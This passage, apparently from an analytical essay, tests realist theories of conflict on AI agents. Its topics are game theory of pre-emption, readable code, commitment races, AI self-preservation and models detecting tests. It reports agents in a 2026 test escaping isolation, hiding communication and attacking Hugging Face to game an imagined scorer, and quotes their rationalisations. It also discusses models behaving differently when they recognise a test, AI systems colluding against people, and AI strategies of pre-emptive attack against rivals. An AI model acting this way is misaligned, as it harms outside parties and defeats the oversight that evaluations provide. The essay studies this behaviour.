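| 0.9 | 30 | 24.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 249.5 | 0.2% |

A patient agent has more to lose from elimination, and even a small risk of it in each period adds up over a long future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-in-500 chance per period is enough to make attacking the better choice. If both agents reason this way, each one's fear gives the other a good reason to be afraid. This is the strongest argument for a realist reading of permanent elimination, because it doesn't assume that either agent is greedy or wants power.

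It also depends on the assumption that a first strike works. If a victim could still do enough damage after being hit to reduce V from 2.5 to 1, the risk needed to justify an attack at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from 2.2% to about 15%. Nuclear strategists rely on the same effect when they protect weapons from a first strike. In an experiment where a single hit removes an agent, the victim can't retaliate, so the results would provide little evidence about systems that can.

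Language models do produce this kind of reasoning. Chupilkin found that models wrote more about pre-emption and vulnerability in their private notes when a third agent was present. But the prompt's ranking of outcomes already pointed to the danger, so the models didn't have to infer it.

### When others protect the weak

With more than two agents, a successful attacker shares the benefits with the other survivors. Suppose a fixed supply of 0.2 apples per step is split evenly among all the agents present. With two agents, removing one raises the survivor's share by 0.1. With three, it raises each survivor's share by only about 0.033, and the survivor that didn't attack gains as much as the one that did, so each agent would rather leave the attack to another. Sharing the benefits lowers V for the attacker, although a larger group also contains more potential attackers.

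Other agents may have a stronger reason to intervene. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose worked it out for states in *The Balance of Power* (1989), a game-theoretic study of when members of an anarchic system survive. In their model, any coalition with more than half of all power can destroy the rest and divide what they had. Take three agents, with invented numbers:

- A has 40 units of power.
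- B has 35.
- C has 25.

A and B together could destroy C. If they divided its power evenly, A would have 52.5 units, more than half, and could then destroy B. B would need at least 15 of C's 25 units to be safe, and no authority could enforce that division. B therefore has a selfish reason to keep C alive. C can also protect itself by giving 10 units to A. A then has exactly half, which B and C together can match. Neither of them will help A destroy the other, because A could then destroy the helper.

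Other agents may have no reason to protect the weakest one. If three agents have 30 units each and a fourth has 10, any two of the stronger agents have more than half the total, and the fourth can't turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose call such a player inessential and expect it to be vulnerable to elimination. In their model, an agent is protected by its usefulness to a coalition, so it can lose that protection without becoming weaker if power shifts among the others.

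A toy experiment can produce this kind of protection only if its agents can choose a target, help a victim and see how strong the others are. Chupilkin's three-player game didn't allow this. Emergence World let agents form coalitions, but a large enough coalition could vote to delete a weak agent as well as to save one.

B will protect C in this way only if it cares enough about what A will do next to turn down an immediate gain. If B has a low discount factor, it will join the attack on C, because it gets its share of the spoils now and doesn't face the danger from A until later. With several agents, permanent elimination and a long horizon can therefore give a bystander a reason to defend a weak rival that it would have had a reason to destroy if the two had been alone.

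## What would change if agents could rewrite, copy and inspect themselves?

A gatherer in DeepMind's apple game can't change its own goals, show its rival what it will do next, or return from a saved copy after an attack. Future AI systems may be able to do all three, because programs are files that other programs can read, edit and copy. Realists built their theories around states, which can't do any of them. Mearsheimer says his theory would fail if states could communicate their intentions to each other, and readable code comes closer to allowing that than anything diplomats have.

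### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two players who each hand a program to a shared computer. The computer runs both programs, and each one can read the other before it chooses a move. Both players submit the same program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first table, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of this program get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the comparison fails and the remaining copy defects. The player that switched then gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

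The game lasts only one round, and the punishment comes in the same move as the defection. It therefore works even if the victim wouldn't survive to retaliate later. But each program has to read the other before either can act, so an agent that strikes before its rival has seen its code escapes the penalty.

The arrangement is also brittle. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that both programs defect if a comment is added to one of them, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two companies would have to agree on their programs' text character by character. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect.

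Tennenholtz also proves more generally that programs that read each other's code and punish any departure from an agreed plan can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. Some of these outcomes are unfair. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 40% of the time. They would average 1.2 and 3.6, and the exploited player would still have no reason to deviate, since deviating would get it at most 1.

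### Proofs instead of matching text

Critch replaces comparing texts with searching for a proof. A program called FairBot looks through all proofs up to k characters long for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The wording of the opponent's code no longer matters, and a defector can't exploit FairBot, because no valid proof can show that a defector cooperates.

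When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so both should run out of proofs and defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. If k is large enough, the two programs cooperate. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result about what proof systems can prove about themselves:

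1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a short proof, the two FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose L has a short proof. The proof system can confirm that this proof exists. Combining that fact with L gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate, and this proof fits within their search limit.
3. The FairBots find it, so they cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if L has a short proof, the FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what L says, so they amount to a proof of L.
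5. When k is large, this proof of L counts as short, so the FairBots do cooperate.

Critch showed that the argument still works when programs can search only proofs of limited length, as any real computer must. The result also covers pairs of programs written very differently, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since formalized a theory of such programs in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

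All this is a long way from practice. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls it hopeless to formally verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. Glass also describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. Neural networks are even harder to verify because their behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values, and nobody knows how to write a formal proof about a large language model's behaviour.

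### Language models as readers of code

A language model can judge what a program will probably do without proving it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

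Whether that is accurate enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent cooperates if it judges that its rival will cooperate, defects otherwise, and judges correctly with probability a. With Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rival gets 3a on average by cooperating and a + 5(1 − a) by defecting, so the rival does better by cooperating if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. The best models exceeded that threshold, but they were tested on strategies that nobody had written to fool them.

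Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs against each other. All the agents ran on the model Kimi K2, and each was told to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception, or to do so using deception where useful. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote code meant mainly to mislead a reader, and they didn't score much higher than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain payoff-maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game.

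The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which was possible because each program played ten rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence about a single encounter, where an agent can protect itself only by reading its opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to cooperate.

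Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In the game, one player has a sum of money and can share it equally or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided which the first player would do. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. The payoffs favour these strategies because, with 60 units at stake, receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs. Also, seven of the nine strategies were conditional, and all seven took from the one that always took.

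Being able to read each other's rules did not always stop strategies from taking from one another. Four of the nine took from the one that always shared. Two strategies designed to protect cooperation also took from each other, because each one's rule called for punishing the other. One punishes anybody who is generous to exploiters, and the other punishes anybody who would take from an unconditional sharer.

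Rivals will usually see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent that may be consistent with several possible programs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led simulated evolution to select more of it. They treat this as a danger because AI systems meant to check on one another could use transparency to collude against people.

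### Races to commit first

An agent that can rewrite itself to commit to peace can commit to aggression in the same way. In Chicken, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If an agent visibly rewrites itself so that it can only defect, its rival gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The rival should therefore cooperate, which gives the committed agent 4. Since both agents can work this out, each has an incentive to commit first, which makes the game a commitment race.

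The danger is that both agents bind themselves before either sees the other do so. If x is the chance that the rival binds itself, binding has an expected payoff of 4(1 − x) and holding back has one of 3(1 − x) + x, so binding is better whenever x is below one half. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each binds itself half the time, and a quarter of encounters end with both locked into defection. If mutual defection meant destruction and had a payoff of −100, each would bind itself only about 1% of the time. Agents that calculate well therefore bind themselves less often when the stakes are higher, but an agent worried about being second has little time to calculate.

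A conditional commitment can remove the incentive to bind oneself to defect. If an agent runs a program that cooperates unless its rival has bound itself to defect, a rival that does so gets 0 instead of 4. The program must be in place and visible before the rival commits, so a peaceful agent also has reason to hurry. But both agents can adopt such a program at once without harm.

All of these commitments depend on an agent running the code it shows. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this because it executes the files that the players submit. Rival AI systems would run on their own hardware, and could show one program while running another, or show the real one and rewrite it later. Self-modification therefore makes promises easier both to make and to break. To be believed, an agent must change itself and then lose the ability to change back, and its rival must be able to verify both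 the change and that it can't be undone.

Such checks must be more reliable if an attack can permanently eliminate a rival. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that honest code is always recognised and that a rival catches forged code with probability b, in which case both defect. Honesty yields 3 and forgery yields b + 5(1 − b), so honesty is better if the rival catches more than half of all forgeries. If an undetected attack eliminated the rival and yielded 50, the rival would have to catch about 96% of forgeries. A neutral computer that both sides trusted to run their programs would solve the problem, but it would be close to an authority that enforces agreements, so the parties would no longer be in anarchy.

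### Bargaining with a rival that may suddenly grow

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Fighting is then worth 40% of the total to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split between 40:60 and 60:40. Goldstein asks why humans and AI systems might still fail to agree on one, and gives three main reasons:

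- They may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure.
- AI may become much stronger later, so humans can't trust it to stick to today's terms.
- They may lack obvious shared limits, such as sparing each other's cities, that would keep a war small.

The second reason is the same commitment problem that made players fight in Tingley's experiment. Goldstein gives reasons to expect it to be severe with AI: systems improve as developers add data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. If power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their terms, as Goldstein notes, citing Fearon, but a sudden jump leaves no time for that.

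Some bargains would shift power between the parties. If humans compromised with an AI system by letting it improve itself a little, it would become slightly stronger and could then demand more. An agreed off-switch has the reverse problem, since accepting one would weaken the AI. Goldstein doubts that a stable compromise is possible in either case. His proposals include capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities better and increasing trade between humans and AI.

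If both parties are AI systems, two of the three obstacles probably shrink. Systems trained in similar ways may analyse evidence similarly, and they could test each other's abilities directly. They are also better placed to agree on limits. Goldstein worries that tit-for-tat breaks down between humans and AI because an AI has no equivalent of human cities or civilians. Two AI systems would both have data centres, stored weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network) and training runs, so each could respond to an attack in kind.

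Humans can expect AI to gain power relative to them, but two AI systems may not know which of them will improve faster. If each is equally likely to make the next jump, neither expects to be weaker tomorrow on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to fight today. It does have a reason once it learns that its rival is about to finish a much larger training run.

Two AI systems might also write a limit on self-improvement into their own code and let each other inspect it, which humans can't do. But a later version of either system could drop the limit, so each would need assurance about every future version of the other, including those not yet designed. Critch's theorem doesn't provide that assurance, because it concerns programs whose text stays fixed.

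### When one system pulls ahead

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single AI system would end up dominating the rest. They consider a leader and a laggard that both want power and reduce the contest to three lengths of time. The leader's attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the laggard's development trails the leader's. The time each system takes to become capable of fighting drops out, since they assume that it is the same for both. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, the leader is almost certain to win. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, its chance falls to about 0.3%.

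Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose what to do. They conclude that we should nearly always expect leaders to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This conclusion depends on their assumptions that a successful attack permanently disempowers the victim, that the systems can't bargain, and that they face each other only once. In the same model, attacking is less attractive when there are more rivals, because the attacker has to defeat all of them. A system with a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, independently, has a 59% chance of beating them all. Attacking is also less attractive when the systems are unsure who is ahead, because a system that may be behind has more reason to defend itself.

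That second finding need not contradict the visible-code experiments, where agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other, because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. An agent learns what a rival will do by reading its strategy, and whether it could beat the rival by measuring its strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that knowing relative strength helps to prevent war when the parties can make a deal and keep it, but their model rules out such deals. By this reasoning, inspection would be most dangerous if it revealed that a rival is weak without making anyone's promises more believable.

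### Back-ups, copies and the spoils of victory

An agent with a back-up has less to lose from an attack, so it has less reason to strike first. In the earlier pre-emption example, with a discount factor of 0.9, if a back-up restores the victim one period later in 90% of cases and peace then resumes, the risk of attack needed to justify striking first rises from 2.2% to about 11% per period.

The rival's back-ups also deter attack. An attacker that wants to remove its rival for good has to find and destroy every copy. If it has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten copies, it has only a 35% chance of destroying them all. Back-ups therefore lengthen what *The Polarity Problem* calls the attack time. But they protect the victim's power much less than its existence. An attacker that seizes all the available computers can ignore the stored files, because a copy that isn't running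 can't fight back.

Rapid copying has the opposite effect because it makes victory more valuable. A state that conquers territory has to govern people who may resist, whereas an AI system that captured a data centre might fill it with copies of itself within hours. In the earlier example of removing a rival for good, if copying raises the winner's income from 4 to 6 per period, the discount factor above which attacking is the better choice falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The captured computers also make the winner stronger straight away, so a small victory could cause the kind of sudden shift in power that Goldstein fears.

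Copies of one system won't necessarily cooperate with each other. In Chupilkin's two-player game, copies of GPT-5 nearly always went to war. Cooperation may depend more on the copies knowing they are alike than on their being alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? Similarity Signals Can Induce Cooperation* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. Tennenholtz's copies cooperate because their code checks for a match, and copies without that check could just as well defect.

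### What has to survive?

People usually know what the end of a state would mean. With an AI system, "survival" could refer to at least three things.

| What the system wants to preserve | What would end it | Would a back-up help? |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | Any shutdown, even for an upgrade | No |
| The weights | Deletion of every copy, and perhaps retraining | Yes |
| The goal | The loss of every system that pursues it, or retraining that changes it | Only if somebody runs the back-up |

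The characters in Emergence World could lose only the first of these, because the models behind them stayed on their developers' computers. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a system would defend its weights or its goal.

Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, some agents ended their own runs to get information for other agents. This is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to keep running. It also doesn't show that those agents were protecting a shared goal, since they may never have cared about continuing to run.

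The differences would affect how a conflict could end. A system that cares only about its weights could surrender if the winner agreed to archive them, a much milder defeat than a conquered state can usually expect. A system that cares about its goal would refuse, because an archived copy does nothing to advance that goal, but it might let a rival delete it if the rival promised to pursue the goal. Two such systems could also rewrite themselves to pursue a weighted mixture of both goals. They would then have nothing to fight over, but each would have to verify that the other was really running the merged version.

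## Does it matter that nothing real is at stake?

When a character died in Emergence World, the language model behind it lost nothing. States that lose wars lose territory and lives, so there is good reason to doubt that a conflict without real losses can show how AI systems would behave when they had something to lose. How serious this problem is depends on which kind of loss is missing.

A *training penalty* is a loss that changes the agent's policy. A *represented loss* is one the agent takes into account when it chooses, whether or not it would really happen. A *real loss* falls on somebody or something outside the experiment. An agent can face any of these without the others.

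The agents in Gathering could lose only the reward from apples they failed to collect. If somebody had secretly connected the beam to a hospital's power supply, so that every hit caused a blackout, the agents would have learned the same policies, because neither the picture they saw nor their reward would have changed. The lack of real stakes is therefore a weak objection to Gathering. A more powerful system trained in the same way would also ignore real harm unless its designers included that harm in the reward. A better objection is that future systems may have differently structured rewards, for example because they gain more from a rival's work than from the rival's absence.

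A prompted language model usually learns nothing during play, so the threat of death can influence it only through the words of the prompt. Earlier training affects how it responds to those words, since developers reward models for finishing tasks and for refusing harmful requests. But the losses the prompt describes have never happened to the model, and it may not treat them as real.

### A real town, a story or a test

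A language model can interpret a prompt about survival as a real situation, as fiction, or as a test. The prompt usually gives it little reason to think the situation is real. A numbered list of permitted moves on a 30-by-30 grid looks much more like a game manual or a textbook exercise than a message from somebody in danger.

A model's behaviour may depend on how it interprets the scenario. If it thinks it is continuing a story, it may write a fight because stories often contain them. If it thinks it is taking a test, it may try to give the answer the examiner wants. That answer is probably restraint if the test seems to be about safety. If the test seems to be about game theory, the model may attack because defection is the textbook choice for a rational player. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that the bias can run either way, since a model may behave well because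 it is being tested or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

If a model acts differently when it thinks a game is real, the attack rate in an experiment could be far too low or far too high, as two invented examples show. Suppose a model believes 80% of its games are safety tests and never attacks in them, but attacks in half of the games it believes are real. The experimenter sees attacks in 10% of games, but the rate in real situations would be 50%. Now suppose the model believes 80% of its games are harmless fiction and attacks in 60% of those, but never attacks when it believes the harm is real. The experimenter sees attacks in 48% of games, but the rate in real situations would be zero.

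Comparisons between two versions of a game are less affected by the model recognising the game as artificial, as long as it is equally likely to do so in both versions. But a new rule can change that likelihood by making the game look more or less like a test.

### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts of language models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The team chose the questions separately for each model because wording that works well for one can work badly for another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that labeled it a test.

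The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The choice of transcripts may explain some of this result. About 44% of the real transcripts show a model working through a longer task, mostly coding, compared with 24% of the test transcripts. But a reader that called every chat a test and every longer task real would score about 0.60, so this difference can't explain most of the result.

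Uuk and colleagues seem to disagree. Their review rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" on the available evidence. But recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, and they reviewed systems released up to mid-2025, so both findings could be right.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. But in other settings, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in tests of whether models exploit loopholes. Both papers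 count only what models write, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Asking models directly whether they are being tested creates another problem, because the question can influence the answer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a request to say whether the situation was a test or real use. GPT-5.2 called it a test in seven of ten runs and was unsure in the other three. But the transcripts showed that models took the request itself as a sign of a test, so their answers don't show what they would have believed without it.

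### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because a flagrantly criminal request may look like a test and also be one that a model would refuse anyway.

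Experiments that change a model's internal activity are better evidence of a cause. The same work cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered the activity that represents being tested and found that this changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that experimenters can sometimes switch off such a habit, although in this case the researchers had trained the habit into the model themselves.

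Other evidence suggests little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. The model best at spotting tests may therefore not be the one that changes its behaviour most.

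Many of these studies measure whether a model refuses a person's harmful request, not whether it attacks another agent. The nearest evidence for survival games comes from the Tokyo experiment, where GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt called the world a game. If that drop wasn't chance, signaling that nothing was at stake made the model less aggressive, which is the opposite of what people fear about consequence-free simulations.

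The role a model plays may also matter. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models playing different characters often remarked that they were being tested, and the character written to be wary of exploitation did so most. Each character went through the questions only once, so this is weak evidence. If it holds up, a model playing a suspicious leader in a crisis game may be more likely to suspect a test than one playing a trusting leader, and an experimenter could mistake the effect of that suspicion for the effect of the character.

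### When people choose for real

People also behave differently when nothing is at stake. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries. Multiplying the prizes by 20 or more made little difference when the prizes were imaginary, but made people much more cautious when the experimenters paid them. Starting a war is a gamble, so this suggests people in unpaid war games will be more willing to fight than they would be if the stakes were real.

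Imaginary stakes can also make people look kinder than they are. In *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2012), people could keep money or give it up to spare someone else painful electric shocks. Those who believed the money and shocks were real kept more money than those who only imagined the choice. Imaginary stakes can therefore make people seem too reckless or too considerate, depending on whether the choice is mainly about risk or about harming someone for gain.

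Economists give participants a real stake by paying them, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a language model. A promise of points or money is more text in the prompt, and the model may treat that as fictional too. An experimenter could train the model on the results of its games, but this adds the expense of training, and the experiment would then test the effects of that training rather than the original model's behavior.

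FeldmanHall and colleagues also found that people's imagined choices came closer to their real ones when the researchers described the situation in more detail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with models in *ConflictBench*, though for a different purpose. They wrote 150 scenarios of conflict between an AI and people. In one, a supervisory AI can prevent an explosion only by diverting power in a way that destroys the AI. Some models read the scenarios as text, and some also saw short videos of the scene as it developed.

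With video, GPT-5 reached the outcome that was better for people in about six more of the 150 scenarios, while a smaller Qwen model did so in ten fewer. Making the danger more vivid therefore had no consistent effect, possibly because some models interpret video poorly. The comparison also can't show what either model would do if it were really about to be destroyed, since neither was in danger in either version.

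### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did real damage during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

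METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They traced the attack to tasks that couldn't be solved. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw the agent has to use. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for using a forbidden method. Many of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

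As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. They did real harm to Hugging Face to avoid an imaginary loss. This is strong evidence that agents can go to great lengths to avoid a loss that isn't real, or even possible.

It is less clear why the agents tried so hard to pass. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents already had an unauthorised message board and internet access. Training may have rewarded that model for using both, which would explain part of the agents' apparent determination in July.

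The agents knew they were in a test and discussed its scorer at length. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the test. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

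This makes it hard to dismiss bad behaviour in simulations by arguing that models would behave better if the harm were real. We can't tell from the incident whether knowing about the test made the agents behave worse, because no comparable group believed it was doing ordinary work.

### Allies against a third party

The agents attacked a company, not each other. About 95% of them were copies of a single OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another. Each had its own task, and one agent's success did not make another's less likely. In the Gathering formula, the rate of picking alone equalled the rate with a rival present, so an agent would have gained nothing by removing its neighbours, whose discoveries could help it a good deal.

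Some agents went further than self-interest would suggest by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chances but might produce information for the others. METR noticed no agents that simply lived off others' work, and explicit trades were rare. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had little time left or thought they had already failed. Other agents also pressured them. One agent with a large budget left hesitated before deciding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

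The agents had disputes. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. No authority on the message board could enforce their rules, yet they divided up work and often obeyed each other's vetoes. Anarchy in this narrow sense did not lead to fighting. But OpenAI could have stopped any of the agents at any time, and a researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which could explain much of the cooperation.

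METR's account of the agents' motives also needs some caution. Its team had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. METR warns that the summaries may have been too charitable to the agents and exaggerated how well they coordinated.

A realist could accept this whole account and remain a realist. States also form alliances against third parties, and realists expect trouble when allies become rivals, but these agents never became rivals. Agents would count against realism only if they stayed at peace while working for principals (the people or organisations they act for) with opposed interests, and while standing to gain by harming each other. These agents all worked for one company, OpenAI. If OpenAI had told them that only the best tenth would pass, each would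 have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself, and perhaps to sabotage the others' runs.

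## What experiment would test realist predictions properly?

In a proper test of realism, agents must be able to gain, or at least protect themselves, by attacking each other, which OpenAI's agents could not do. The test also needs predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. Realists have mostly written about states in more general terms, so an experimenter has to specify the predictions before running the first game.

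### Four predictions that could fail

The oldest prediction comes from Hobbes, who argued that people with no authority over them distrust each other, see that striking first helps them survive, and stay in a state of war until they accept a power that can reward and punish them. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) applies this argument to learning agents. The first prediction below comes from Waltz's version of the argument, which is about states, and the others come from balance-of-power theory, Jervis and Mearsheimer.

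Realism has two main rival explanations. Institutionalists think parties can keep the peace through their own rules, records and habits, without a superior power. The other view is that the agents' traits matter more than their situation.

| Realist prediction | Measure | If agents can build institutions | If character matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an enforcer raises arming and attack, even among agents that want only to survive | Share of agents that arm, and share that attack unprovoked | A rise that fades as agents set up their own rules | Bigger gaps between models than between conditions |
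| Weak agents ally against the strongest | How often weak bystanders side against the strongest agent | They side with the victim, whoever attacked | They side with agents like themselves |
| A first-strike advantage raises attack | Unprovoked attacks when surprise usually works and when it doesn't | Little effect while agreements hold | Some models attack either way, others never |
| Unreadable intentions raise attack | Unprovoked attacks when agents can and can't see a partner's aims | Depends on whether promises are binding | Depends on what those aims are |

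The agents in the first test must score points only for surviving. If they also scored for conquest, greed could explain the attacks.

The second prediction, that agents balance against the strongest, is easiest to separate from rival explanations when one weak agent attacks another while the strongest stays peaceful. Bystanders who are balancing should still worry about the strongest, while those defending a rule should turn on the attacker. Counting alliances isn't enough to tell these motives apart. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), people could spend their resources on earning, plunder or protection, and allowing them to form groups did not increase cooperation.

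Under the third prediction, attacks need not rise steadily with the advantage of attacking. *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton, 1997) tested a model in which theft goes from none to full and then back to partial as attack becomes more effective. People's choices moved clearly towards that pattern over eight periods. An experimenter who compared a moderate advantage with a large one could therefore see attacks fall and wrongly count this against the theory.

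Arguments for striking first also tend to assume that the two parties are alone. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the problem and found that ten assume a known set of players. In one of Dam's examples, an agent faces a neighbour certain to keep attacking it. Over three steps, the agent can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, provided nobody else acts. But an unseen third party might punish the strike, or protect an agent that held back. Striking is certain to be the better choice only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen party acting at 44.5% or less. With two hundred later steps instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, whether striking is better depends on what the agent believes about unseen parties. The experimenter should therefore tell the agents whether anybody else could turn up.

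### Experiments that already vary enforcement

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* didn't vary an enforcer, and it leaves institutional constraints for later work. The experiment that comes closest to doing so is about markets. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of language models run competing firms that decide how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can profit at their customers' expense by quietly dividing the goods between them. The team compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each:

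- The firms had no rule against collusion.
- The prompt contained a written ban.
- A program watched the market and imposed penalties that it had published in advance.

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs with no rule to 5.6% with penalties, while the written ban alone made no reliable difference. The program changed only the consequences of the firms' decisions and what the firms knew about those consequences. This is good evidence that language-model agents can respond to enforcement even when they ignore an unenforced ban. It is also consistent with Emergence World, where agents committed assaults even though the prompt had called assault criminal.

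The 90 runs come from only six combinations of models, so the result says less about models in general than the number of runs suggests. More importantly, collusion is a form of cooperation between rivals. With no authority over them, these rivals often cooperated too well, and the enforcer broke up their cooperation. The experiment therefore shows that an enforcer can change behaviour, but not that its absence makes agents hostile. (The firms could only set quantities, so they had no means of attack.)

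An older experiment did include violence. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents running on the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 in a world with scarce food and land. Agents could farm, trade or rob. A victim could resist, or concede and permanently accept the robber as its superior. Eventually one agent became sovereign over all the others, directly or through a chain of superiors. Over 85 runs, robbery averaged 39% of all actions before that point and 4% afterwards.

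This is a before-and-after comparison, so although it resembles Hobbes's theory on a small scale, it doesn't isolate the sovereign's effect. By the time a sovereign emerged, the agents also had longer memories of who usually won. The rules also prevented subordinates from resisting a superior, which by itself reduces the number of fights. Dai and colleagues could have separated the sovereign's effect from everything else that changes with time by giving a random half of the runs a sovereign on the first day.

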